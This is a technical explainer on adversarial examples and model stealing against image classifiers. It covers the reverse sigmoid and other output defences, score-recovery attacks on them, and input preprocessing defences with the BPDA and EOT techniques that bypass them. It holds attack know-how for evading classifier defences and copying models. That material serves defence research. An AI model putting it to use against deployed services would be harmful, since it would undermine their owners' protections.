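# Post-processing defences against adversarial examples: the reverse sigmoid, its successors, and how they differ from input preprocessing

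## What does an adversarial attack learn from a model's output?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. The input is usually a photograph, and changes to its pixels that are often too faint for a person to notice can make a network label a cat as a fox. Defenders have tried retraining the classifier, transforming its inputs and altering its outputs. A post-processing defence, or output defence, leaves the classifier and its inputs unchanged and applies a function to the classifier's scores before anyone outside sees them. The reverse sigmoid, an early design from 2018, was meant to hinder people who copy models, while later designs are aimed at adversarial examples directly. Many attackers search for adversarial examples by reading the scores, so false scores should misdirect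 the search.

### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, an image is a long list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network turns this list into one unbounded score per class. These scores are the logits. Suppose a network with three classes receives a picture of a cat and computes logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for fox and 1.0 for dog. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit z and dividing by the sum of the results:

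p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The three exponentials are about 54.6, 12.2 and 2.7, which gives 78.6% for cat, 17.5% for fox and 3.9% for dog. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax never changes the order.

The most important quantity for an attacker is the margin, which is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. For the cat, it is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 in logits, or about 0.61 in probabilities. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses the margin between logits, while *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses the margin between probabilities. The choice makes little difference, because anyone who sees exact probabilities can recover the logit margin (the natural logarithm of 78.6/17.5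 is 1.5), even if the service keeps its logits private.

When the margin is zero, two classes tie for the highest score. The inputs where this happens form the decision boundary, and an image that crosses it gets a different label. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) points out that lowering the margin tends to push the image towards the nearest part of the boundary, because the margin always subtracts the score of whichever rival class currently ranks highest.

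Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, define an adversarial example by three conditions. Let x be an image of d numbers with correct class y, and let f_k be the score for class k. A changed image x̂ is adversarial if

argmax_k f_k(x̂) ≠ y,  ‖x̂ − x‖_p ≤ ε,  and x̂ ∈ [0,1]^d.

The first condition makes the label wrong, the second limits the change to the image, and the third keeps x̂ a valid image. Without the second, an attacker could replace the image with a photograph of a fox. The subscript p determines how the change is measured. With p = ∞, no number may change by more than ε. With p = 2, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can alter a few pixels heavily if the rest change little. A common setting for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is p = ∞ and ε = 0.05, which lets each number change by up to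 a twentieth of its range. A targeted attack, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong label, is harder than an untargeted one, in which any wrong label will do.

### Four attackers

Someone who has the model's parameters can mount a white-box attack. The parameters make it possible to compute the gradient, which gives, for every number in the image, the direction and rate at which a small change would alter the model's error. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, describe the two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method takes one step,

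x_adv = x + α · sign(∇_x ℓ(f(x), y)),

where ℓ is the loss (a measure of how badly the model does on the true label y) and α is the step size. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step many times and after each one pulls the image back inside the limit ε. A white-box attacker has no need of the scores that a service chooses to return.

Other attackers have only black-box access to the model. In a score-based attack, the attacker sends inputs to the model and uses the probabilities or logits it returns. In a label-only attack (also called decision-based), the attacker uses only the predicted class. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, found both kinds of access among the commercial services of the time. Clarifai's detector of indecent images returned a probability. Google Cloud Vision returned confidence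 scores for only the top few classes, and these did not add up to one. Google Photos returned labels without scores. Queries also cost money. After the first 2,500, Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand, so an attack with a million queries cost about $2,400. Researchers therefore give each attack a query budget, which is the number of queries it may make for one input.

The same authors measured how much the scores help an attacker. They attacked one ImageNet classifier with ε = 0.05, aiming each image at a randomly chosen wrong class. With the probabilities of all classes, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, it succeeded on 93.6% and needed 49,624. With only the label, it succeeded on 90% and needed 2.7 million, though this test used 100 images instead of 1,000. Attacks of every kind have since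 come to need far fewer queries, but a gap remained in 2022, when Chen and colleagues put the numbers at dozens of queries with scores and thousands without.

In the cat example, the label is "cat" everywhere on the cat's side of the boundary. A change that halves the margin produces the same label as one that doubles it, so an attacker without scores has to work from images that already have the wrong label.

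The fourth attacker uses a transfer attack, which computes an adversarial example on a substitute model whose gradients are available and then submits it to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) notes that the attacker needs information about the training data to build the substitute. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based and 30 transfer attacks and found that the best score-based attacks were hybrids, which combine guidance from a substitute model with checks against the target's scores.

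### Two ways to search with scores

Some score-based attackers try to reconstruct the gradient that they cannot compute. The estimator that Javeri and colleagues give as the widely used one is

g = (1/m) Σ_i [ (f(x + μu_i) − f(x)) / μ ] · u_i.

Here f is the margin, μ is a small step, and u_1 to u_m are random directions, each with one component for every number in the image. For example, if the cat's margin is 1.500, the step is 0.001 and the margin at x + μu is 1.498, then the slope along u is (1.498 − 1.500)/0.001 = −2, and u contributes −2u to the sum. A single direction reveals little about any particular pixel, because u changes all of them at once. Over many directions the effects of the other pixels tend to cancel, and g approaches the true gradient (strictly, the gradient of a slightly smoothed margin). The attacker moves the image a short way against g, pulls it back inside the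 limit and starts again.

Each estimate takes m + 1 queries. The older method changed one number at a time, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers. Ilyas and colleagues reported that using random directions, in opposite pairs u and −u, took two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation.

A slightly false score can badly distort the attacker's gradient estimate. If the model returns a margin of 1.502 at x + μu instead of 1.498, the direction contributes +2u instead of −2u and pushes the next step the wrong way. The attacker divides the score difference by 0.001, so an error of 0.004 changes the estimated slope by 4.

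Random search dispenses with slopes. The attacker makes a random change to the best image so far, queries the model once, and applies a rule:

keep the new image if its margin is lower than the margin of the best image so far; otherwise discard it.

This search uses only the order of the two margins, so a false score affects the search only by reversing that order.

Suppose the attacker's best image so far has a margin of 1.5 for cat over fox, which the model reports accurately. The attacker alters a patch of pixels to make candidate A, for which the network computes logits of 3.8 for cat and 2.6 for fox. The margin has fallen to 1.2, so the attacker should keep the change. But if an output defence returns 4.2 for cat and leaves fox at 2.6, the attacker sees a margin of 1.6 and discards a good step. The defence can also make the attacker keep a bad step. Candidate B has true logits of 4.1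 for cat and 2.2 for fox, so the margin has risen to 1.9, but the defence returns 3.6 for cat and the attacker sees a margin of 1.4.

| Candidate | True margin | Right decision | Returned margin | Attacker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | keep | 1.6 | discard |
| B | 1.9 | discard | 1.4 | keep |

The second mistake has a longer effect. The attacker now works from an image that is further from the boundary than the original, but has recorded its margin as 1.4. A later candidate whose true and reported margins are both 1.45 would improve on the current image's true margin of 1.9, but the rule would reject it.

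In both cases the returned label is still the correct one, "cat". A defence is label-preserving if it never changes which class ranks first. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, distinguish the true margin from the observed one for this reason. A label-preserving defence can distort the size of the observed margin, but it cannot hide when the true margin drops below zero, because the label changes at that point. The defence therefore has to keep the search from getting that far.

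### Square Attack

Most of the tests in later sections use one random-search attack, Square Attack. Its p = ∞ version begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which every colour value moves up or down by the full ε. At each iteration it picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel inside the square to +ε or −ε relative to the original image, and applies the rule above. The squares start at 5% of the image's area, or 50 pixels on a side for a 224 by 224 pixel image, and shrink on a fixed schedule. The attack stops as soon as the model mislabels the image.

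The shape matters because these image networks begin by sliding small square filters over the picture, and a square patch covers more complete filter positions than any other shape of the same area. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, a common image network, attacks using squares needed 73 queries on average, while attacks that changed the same number of randomly scattered pixels needed 339.

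Their main test allowed each attack up to 10,000 queries per image on three normally trained ImageNet networks, with ε = 0.05. Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and 0.0% for both ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Its successful attacks averaged 197, 73 and 31 queries respectively. On VGG-16 the median was 1, so the initial stripes were enough in at least half of the successful attacks. SignHunter, which had the next-lowest average, needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries.

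Testers of defences also like Square Attack because it doesn't use gradients. Some defences appear strong because of gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. On a network for handwritten digits where masking was a known problem, PGD with 100 restarts still left 36.0% of the images correctly classified (at p = 2, ε = 2.5). Square Attack left 2.4%, in a single run and without access to the parameters. It still depends on scores, though, because it uses the returned margin to decide whether to keep or discard each square, and an output defence can change that margin.

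Square Attack is also no longer the strongest score-based attack. Zheng and colleagues rank it first among random-search methods but behind hybrids that use a substitute model. Chen and colleagues left such hybrids out of their tests, arguing that they require access to training data. That is a fair reason for some services, but less so for a classifier trained on public photographs. A good result against Square Attack is evidence about attackers who have only the scores.

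### What a defence would have to achieve

A white-box attacker has the model and can read its logits before an output defence alters them, so the defence would have to make the gradient useless despite that access.

A post-processing defence against a score-based attacker would have to make the observed margin change in the wrong direction often enough to use up the attacker's query budget. It would also have to do this against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works. Such an attacker might repeat queries and average the scores, or notice that margins tend to rise when they should fall and reverse the acceptance rule. The returned scores would also have to stay accurate enough for honest users, who receive the same scores.

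A label-only attacker ignores the scores, so changing them does not slow the search, and a label-preserving defence leaves the labels unchanged. In a transfer attack, the attacker searches on a substitute model, so the defence would have to make that substitute a poor guide to the target. It may manage this if the attacker trains the substitute on the target's returned scores. An attacker who starts from public data or a downloaded model may send the target nothing until the adversarial example is finished.

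## What is the reverse sigmoid, and what was it built to stop?

Model stealing means copying a classifier through its query service. The thief submits a large set of unlabelled images, collects the answers, and trains a new network to give the same ones. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) classes this as an attack on confidentiality, and adversarial examples as an attack on integrity. A stolen copy can also serve as the substitute model in a transfer attack, where the attacker crafts adversarial examples on the substitute and uses them against the original.

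*Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposed the reverse sigmoid to stop model stealing, in which a thief trains a copy of a model on its answers to queries. Stealing takes fewer queries when the model returns probabilities, because "78.6% cat, 17.5% fox, 3.9% dog" gives the copy more to learn from than "cat" does. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a copy trained on probabilities reproduced 97% of the original's labels after 300 images, while a copy trained only on labels reached 96% with 19,200. Image-classification services then charged about $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries, so even 19,200 labelled images would have cost a thief only $19 to $192.

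A service can withhold its probabilities from model thieves, but then honest users lose them too. Lee and colleagues wanted the service to keep returning probabilities that ranked the right class first, but to change the values so that a thief couldn't use them to train a good copy of the model.

### From the thief's loss to the formula

The thief trains the copy by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is

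L = −Σ_j y_j log f(x)_j.

Here y_j is the probability that the service returns for class j, and f(x)_j is the copy's own probability for that class. The defence replaces the service's probabilities with altered ones, ŷ_j, chosen to make this loss large. To find them, Lee and colleagues assume that the copy is already perfect, so that f(x)_j equals the true y_j and the loss becomes −Σ_j ŷ_j log y_j. The factor −log y_j is close to zero for a likely class and large for an unlikely one. Moving probability from the top class to the unlikely ones therefore raises the loss, and a thief who trains a perfect copy to lower it moves the copy's probabilities away from the true ones.

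The altered probabilities still have to sum to 1 and keep the top class on top, and the owner needs a way to control how far they stray. Lee and colleagues subtract a correction r from each probability and rescale:

ŷ_j = α (y_j − r(y_j)), with r(y_j) = β (s(z_j) − 1/2).

The function s is the sigmoid, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from minus to plus infinity. The correction therefore lies between −β/2 and +β/2. The factor α scales the results so that they sum to 1.

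The loss is greatest when z_j goes to plus infinity for the top class, which subtracts β/2, and to minus infinity for the unlikely classes, which adds β/2 to each. Corrections that extreme would destroy most of the information in the probabilities. Lee and colleagues chose a milder version that depends on the probability itself:

z_j = γ s⁻¹(y_j), where s⁻¹(y) = ln(y / (1 − y)).

The inverse sigmoid s⁻¹ is positive for probabilities above one half, negative for those below, and grows without limit as y approaches 1. The parameter γ controls how quickly the correction approaches its maximum. Putting the pieces together gives the reverse sigmoid:

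ŷ_j = α ( y_j − β ( s(γ s⁻¹(y_j)) − 1/2 ) ).

With β = 1 and γ = 0.1, the cat image from the previous section comes back as 69.4% cat, 19.7% fox and 10.9% dog.

### One reported score, two possible truths

The formula is easiest to follow with two classes. The correction to one class is then exactly the opposite of the correction to the other, so the results already sum to 1 and α = 1. With β = 1 and γ = 0.1 again:

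| True confidence | Correction | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.055 | 0.845 |
| 0.975 | 0.091 | 0.884 |
| 0.9982 | 0.153 | 0.845 |
| 0.999 | 0.166 | 0.833 |

The reported confidence rises with the true confidence until the true confidence reaches about 97.5%. Above that point, the correction grows faster than the true confidence, so the reported confidence falls. A true confidence of 99.9999% is reported as 70%, and with β = 1 the reported confidence approaches 50% as the true confidence approaches 100%.

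A thief's perfect copy of the model has a loss of about 0.008 on that image if the service reports its true output of 0.999, but about 1.16 if it reports 0.833.

The bend in the curve also stops the thief from undoing the formula to recover the true probabilities. A reported confidence of 0.845 may stand for 0.90 or for 0.9982. Because each class's number can have two origins, Lee and colleagues count up to 2^K possible combinations for an image when there are K classes. The thief can rule out many of them because true probabilities sum to 1, but in the two-class case two candidates remain.

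The reverse sigmoid distorts the output more when there are more classes. Suppose a model with ten classes gives the top class 99% and splits the remaining 1% evenly among the other nine. The defence adds to each of those nine probabilities, then uses α to scale all ten values down. The service returns 37% for the top class and 7% for each of the others.

The formula also doesn't guarantee that the top class stays on top. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, a model that gives four classes 40%, 35%, 24.9% and 0.1% would return 26.0%, 24.7%, 22.2% and 27.2%, so the least likely class ranks first. This requires the original probabilities to be spread over several classes, and Lee and colleagues observe that the top class tends to stay the same when one class dominates.

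### Tests against thieves

Lee and colleagues tested the defence on five image datasets and on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. For the image datasets, they held back a third of the training images and gave them, without labels, to the thief, who could send 19,200 queries. The thief knew the protected model's architecture and had unlimited computing power for training. "Agreement" in the table below is the share of test inputs on which two models give the same label.

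| Dataset | Copy's agreement, no defence | Copy's agreement, reverse sigmoid | Labels the defence left unchanged | Protected model's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93% | 68% | 99% | 99%, 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95% | 70% | 99% | 87%, 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 40% | 85% | 75%, 73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 2% | 100% | 43%, 43% |
| STL-10 | 62% | 37% | 99% | 51%, 51% |
| IMDB | 84% | 60% | 100% | 81%, 81% |

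Agreement fell by at least 24 percentage points on every dataset, and on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%, the copy was worthless. The drop was consistent partly because the researchers tuned β and γ separately for each dataset. They looked for values that lowered agreement by at least 20 points, then chose those that kept the returned scores closest to the true ones.

On CIFAR-10, the reverse sigmoid changed 15% of the labels but lowered accuracy by only two points, so many of the changes probably affected images that the model had already misclassified. Random noise, a simpler defence, was nearly as effective there. It was restricted so that it never reordered the classes, and it limited the copy to 46% agreement without changing any labels. On the other datasets, the reverse sigmoid was clearly better than this noise. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the copy reached 70% agreement against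 the reverse sigmoid and 95% against the noise.

The defence also seemed to work better for more accurate models. On CIFAR-10, a protected model with 73% accuracy yielded a copy with 36%, while one with 22% accuracy yielded a copy with 21%. This fits the formula, which distorts confident predictions most. But some of the gap between a copy and its protected model would exist without the defence, because copying is imperfect.

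The drawback was heavy distortion. On MNIST, the returned probabilities differed from the true ones by an average of 0.17 per class, or 1.7 in total over ten classes, out of a maximum possible total of 2.

### Thieves who know about the defence

The thief in those tests trained on the false scores as if they were genuine. Lee and colleagues also tried four better-informed thieves on CIFAR-10:

| Thief's method | Agreement with the original |
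|---|---|
| Builds the same reverse sigmoid into the copy | 10% |
| Trains with squared error instead of cross-entropy | 18% |
| Learns to invert the formula | 22% |
| Discards the scores and uses only labels | 78% |

A thief can copy the defence into their own model, hoping that both models will then distort their scores in the same way. Training fails because different logits can produce the same reported score, which sends the wrong gradients back through the network, and the copy ends up no better than guessing among ten classes. Training with squared error has the same problem. To test whether a thief could instead undo the distortion, Lee and colleagues supplied 16,670 pairs of true and altered scores and trained a small network to recover the true scores from the altered ones. The recovered scores were closer to the true scores than the altered ones were, but the copy trained on them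 was still poor.

These three results are weaker evidence than they look, because all three "informed" methods did worse than ignoring the defence, which got the thief to 40%. The results show that these particular methods were bad, and a capable thief would have dropped them.

Against a label-preserving defence, a thief can always ignore the scores and train on the labels alone. No such defence can therefore reduce a sensible thief's success below what labels alone achieve. On CIFAR-10, that was 78% agreement, close to the 82% for an undefended model. Reaching 78% took 19,200 queries with labels alone, compared with 4,800 with unaltered probabilities.

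Lee and colleagues therefore aimed only to make the scores so useless that a thief would do best to discard them. If they succeeded, the thief would need 4 times as many queries on CIFAR-10 and about 64 times as many on MNIST.

### Recovering the true scores

Later attacks suggest that thieves need not fall back that far. In *D-DAE*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023) introduced an attack that repairs the scores before training on them. According to *QUEEN* (2024), the attacker first uses classifiers trained for the purpose to identify the service's defence. The attacker then trains small "shadow" models, whose clean outputs are known, and uses them to teach a generative network to turn altered scores back into clean ones. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) uses the same sequence of detection and recovery, and reports that it raised the accuracy of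 stolen models by up to 82.42% against four output defences.

In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested D-DAE and their own attack, Partial Bayes, on the reverse sigmoid. Their attacker knows the formula and its parameters, and so can build a table of clean scores and the altered scores they would produce. When the service returns an answer, the attacker averages all the clean scores in the table that lead to roughly that answer. In the two-class example, an answer of 0.845 would match entries near 0.90 and entries near 0.9982, and the average would lean towards whichever is more common in the table. The attacker never learns which candidate was right for a given image, but the average has the smallest expected squared error.

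The attacker in these tests sent 50,000 natural photographs to each model. Tang and colleagues set β so that the total change to any prediction stayed near 1.0, half the possible maximum. The defence changed no labels. The figures are the stolen model's accuracy on the original task.

| Protected model trained on | No defence | Plain attack | D-DAE | Partial Bayes | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
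| Caltech256 | 83.00% | 76.92% | 80.76% | 82.81% | 72.47% |
| CUB200 | 71.28% | 57.71% | 61.41% | 71.35% | 49.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.96% | 62.80% | 63.61% | 65.44% | 55.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.32% | 84.86% | 85.62% | 86.58% | 83.51% |

Partial Bayes came within a percentage point of the result without the defence every time. This may somewhat overstate how well it works, because Tang and colleagues limited the table to clean scores near the true ones, and a real attacker may not know which scores those are. D-DAE does not use that table, and it also beat the plain attack on all four models.

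The plain attack undermines the original claim just as much. A thief who didn't try to recover the original scores still did better with the altered scores than with labels alone, so at this level of distortion the reverse sigmoid gave the thief no reason to discard the scores.

Averaging helps an attacker less. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) gives the smoothing attack as an example of score recovery. This attack averages the model's answers to several slightly altered copies of each image. Tang and colleagues found that it reached 75.98% against the reverse sigmoid on Caltech256, slightly below the plain attack. The reverse sigmoid is a fixed function, so it adds no random errors that averaging could cancel.

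Designers of rival defences had already criticised the amount of distortion. They measure it by the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and returned probabilities. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, found that the reverse sigmoid could ruin a stolen model while barely affecting the protected model's accuracy, but only at ℓ1 distances that they considered unusable. With the average distance limited to 0.5, it raised the error of a stolen CIFAR-10 model from 9.0% to 9.3%, while their own defence, GRAD², raised it to 15.5%. For each query, GRAD² calculates which change to the scores would push the thief's training furthest in a chosen direction.

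Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023) reported more favourable results for the reverse sigmoid in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*. They allowed an ℓ1 distance of 0.9 and at most one percentage point of extra error in the protected model. Under those limits, the reverse sigmoid raised the error of a copy trained to read house numbers from 30.9% to 51.1%, but on CIFAR-10 only from 18.0% to 19.2%. A CIFAR-10 query took 0.10 milliseconds with or without the reverse sigmoid, compared with 4.09 milliseconds for GRAD².

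Khaled and colleagues' own design keeps the formula but applies the correction only when the top probability exceeds a threshold, which they set equal to β. This change raised the house-number error to 59.7% under the same limits. They did not test either version against a thief who tries to recover the clean scores, which Tang and colleagues' results suggest is the main threat.

### From thieves to adversarial examples

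Lee and colleagues saw protection against adversarial examples as a side benefit. They point out that a stolen copy allows white-box attacks on a service that keeps its parameters private. They also note that a thief who works from labels may get a copy with the right top classes but the wrong probabilities, and suggest that this could matter to someone using it to generate adversarial examples. They did not measure whether transfer attacks from such copies fail more often.

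The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely available software library, now includes a ReverseSigmoid class in its *art.defences.postprocessor* module. The class's default settings are the β = 1 and γ = 0.1 of the examples above. The module describes its contents as defences against "adversarial attacks", a phrase that can cover model stealing but that many readers will take to mean adversarial examples. The documentation does not explain when or why the developers added the class. However, a postprocessor in the toolbox takes an array of predictions and returns an altered array, so any function of the scores fits, whatever attack its inventors meant it to stop. Surveys still classify the reverse sigmoid as a defence against model stealing, as *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) does.

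An arXiv search found no direct test of the reverse sigmoid against attackers who search for adversarial examples, although one may exist elsewhere. The predictions that follow are inferred from the formula and are not published results.

Take the two-class model again, and suppose that an attacker starts from an image of a cat that the model classifies with a confidence of 0.999. As the attack moves towards the decision boundary, the scores change like this:

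| True confidence in "cat" | Reported confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.833 |
| 0.9982 | 0.845 |
| 0.975 | 0.884 |
| 0.90 | 0.845 |
| 0.60 | 0.590 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 |

The reverse sigmoid misleads a random-search attacker in the first steps. If a small change lowers the true confidence to 0.9982, the reported confidence rises and the attacker discards the change. If a change raises the true confidence to 0.9995, the reported confidence falls to 0.818, so the attacker keeps the change and moves further from the boundary. A search with small steps could use up its whole query budget this way.

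Below about 0.975, the reported scores again rise and fall with the true ones. They are still slightly false, but random search uses only their order, which is correct all the way to the boundary. The cat image from the previous section, at 78.6%, starts in this range. With the default settings, the reported margin (in probabilities) would fall from 0.50 to 0.42 for candidate A and rise to 0.57 for candidate B, so the attacker would make the right decision both times.

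The defence would therefore depend on the attacker starting from a very confident prediction and taking small steps. It works over a wider range of confidences when there are more classes. With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly, it reverses the scores above a true confidence of about 0.89. A large enough step can still get past it. In the two-class case, a single change that takes the true confidence from 0.999 to below about 0.883 also lowers the reported confidence, and the search then proceeds normally. Square Attack's opening stripes can cause a drop this large.

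At a true confidence of 0.999, the reverse sigmoid makes the reported score change about 21 times as fast as the true one, in the opposite direction. An attacker who estimates gradients without knowing this will move away from the decision boundary, but one who knows about the reversal can flip the sign and get a stronger signal than an undefended model would give. For example, if a service rounds its scores to two decimals, true confidences of 0.999 and 0.9982 both come back as 1.00 without the defence, but as 0.83 and 0.85 with it.

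The attacker may not know whether an image starts above the turning point, but can run two searches side by side. One lowers the reported margin from the beginning, and the other raises it until it peaks and then lowers it. For a two-class model, this would take roughly twice as many queries as choosing the right search at the start.

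## How does changing the output differ from changing the input?

The reverse sigmoid changes what a classifier returns. Other defences change what it receives, for example by compressing each image or adding noise to it. If f is the classifier, which turns an image x into scores, the two designs are

preprocessing: f(t(x)),  post-processing: s(f(x)).

Preprocessing applies a function t to the image, while post-processing applies a function s to the scores. Both can make the margin that a score-based attacker observes differ from the true one. Fu and colleagues point out that preprocessing does this indirectly, since changing the image affects the scores in ways that are hard to predict and may also change the label. With post-processing, the defender sees the true scores and decides which numbers to return.

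### Why a label-preserving defence removes no adversarial examples

Take an image x with correct class y, and let A be the set of its adversarial examples when there is no defence. An adversarial example x̂ must meet three conditions, and only the one on the label, argmax_k f_k(x̂) ≠ y, involves the scores.

A label-preserving s satisfies

argmax_k s_k(f(x̂)) = argmax_k f_k(x̂) for every image x̂.

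Replacing f(x̂) with s(f(x̂)) therefore does not change which images satisfy the condition on the label, so the defended classifier has the same set A.

The argument also holds for a randomized s, as long as no random draw changes the top class. It applies to the reverse sigmoid only where the reverse sigmoid leaves the top class unchanged.

Clean accuracy therefore stays the same, and the nearest adversarial example is exactly as far away as before. An adversarial example found without reading the model's scores still works. Accordingly, Fu and colleagues say that their output defence has no effect on label-only attacks. The proof does not show how hard it is to find an adversarial example by reading the scores.

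### How preprocessing moves the boundary

With preprocessing, the classifier labels t(x̂) rather than x̂, so the condition on the label becomes argmax_k f_k(t(x̂)) ≠ y. The limit ε still applies to the image the attacker submits, before t changes it, as *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) sets out.

A toy image with a single pixel shows what can happen. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" for values from 0.30 to 0.60 and "fox" for all others. The defence rounds the value to the nearest of 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. Only 0.50 lies in the cat range, so the defended classifier answers "cat" for values from 0.375 to 0.625. Let the attacker change the pixel by up to 0.03:

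| Clean value, a cat | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | The attacker can reach 0.61, a fox | 0.61 rounds to 0.50, so the attack fails |
| 0.39 | No adversarial example | The attacker can reach 0.36, which rounds to 0.25, a fox |
| 0.34 | Correct | The clean image rounds to 0.25 and gets the label "fox" |

Rounding has removed one adversarial example, created another and mislabelled a clean image. Real preprocessors have the same three effects, and the defender hopes the first effect outweighs the other two.

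Some preprocessors introduce a new weakness. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker builds a large image that looks quite different once the service shrinks it. The classifier labels the small image correctly, but a person who saw the large one would disagree with the label. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* exploits this weakness together with those of the classifier, and reports that most defences against scaling attacks then fail.

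### Rounding and compression

Adversarial changes are usually small, so a defender may try to erase them by discarding fine detail. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels or smooths the image. JPEG compression represents each 8-by-8-pixel block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the fine patterns most heavily.

Four-bit quantisation leaves 16 levels per colour channel, about 0.067 apart. An attacker with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, cannot change how a value on one of these levels is rounded, because the halfway point is 0.033 away. But a tiny increase can carry a value just below a halfway point past it, and the rounded value then changes by 0.067, more than twice ε.

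Rounding also disrupts white-box attacks through gradient masking. A small change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the computed gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced a way round it in 2018, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real preprocessor when computing the scores, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The simplest substitute pretends that t returns its input unchanged:

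∇_x ℓ(f(t(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z ℓ(f(z), y), evaluated at z = t(x).

Suppose a pixel in the toy image has the value 0.60, which rounds to 0.50. The gradient at 0.50 indicates that a higher value would raise the model's loss, so the attacker raises the original pixel by 0.01. The rounded value is still 0.50, so the label doesn't change. After two more steps the pixel passes 0.625, the rounded value jumps to 0.75, and the attack succeeds.

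The approximate gradient has to point in roughly the right direction. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how several preprocessors change clean images and found that smoothing filters and JPEG leave the images nearly unchanged. This explains why treating t as if it did nothing works well against these preprocessors.

### Attackers who see only labels

Preprocessing can waste an attacker's effort even when the attacker sees only labels and so has no gradient for a defence to hide. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured this effect by attacking an ImageNet classifier with HopSkipJump, which starts from an image with the wrong label and moves it as close as possible to the original. A smaller final distance means a stronger attack.

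| Preprocessor | Distance, attacker ignores it | Distance, attacker models it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Neural compression (one of several models tested) | 25.1 | 15.8 |
| SwinIR, a neural denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |

The resizing result arises because this kind of resizing keeps about one pixel in 21 and ignores the rest. An attacker who spreads a change evenly over all the pixels therefore makes it about √21, or 4.6, times as long as necessary, and 3.6 × 4.6 is almost exactly 16.5.

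An attacker who knows about the resizing can shrink the image first and run the attack at the smaller size. They then compute the full-size image closest to the original that shrinks to the adversarial one. Quantisation and JPEG need a different method because their outputs jump between fixed values. For these, the attacker preprocesses each query before sending it, works out which of the surviving changes affect the label, and uses a smooth version of the preprocessor to translate those changes back to the original image.

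With JPEG, the informed attacker needed less than half the distance needed against the bare classifier, so compression may have made this model easier to fool. The pattern doesn't hold for every attack. In targeted attacks with another method, QEBA, 4-bit quantisation still increased the informed attacker's distance from 19.1 to 28.8. The neural preprocessors also kept much of their effect, so the abstract's claim that informed attacks do as well as attacks on the bare model holds only for simple preprocessors.

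The attacker must first find out which preprocessor the service uses, which Sitawarin and colleagues do by guessing and checking. They use about 40 queries to build two images that differ by 1/255 in a single pixel but get different labels. Almost any further change is likely to push both images to the same side of the decision boundary. To test a guess such as "JPEG at quality 60", the attacker changes both images in a way that this preprocessor would erase. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before and the labels still differ. If it is wrong, at least one label will probably flip.

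On models hosted by Hugging Face, a public repository, this took an average of 70 queries for JPEG and 52 for cropping. Resizing took 632 if the attacker considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels, but 49 if they tried only common settings. The attacker does this only once and can then attack any number of images. The same attacker can skip this work against an output defence that preserves labels.

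### Randomness and averaging

An attacker can learn a fixed preprocessor, so some defenders choose the preprocessor t at random for every query, for example by resizing the image to a random size or adding random noise. A gradient computed for one choice of t may be wrong for the next.

The standard reply is expectation over transformation (EOT), from work by Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok. The attacker draws the transformation H times and averages the gradients:

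g = (1/H) Σ_h ∇_x ℓ(f(t_h(x)), y).

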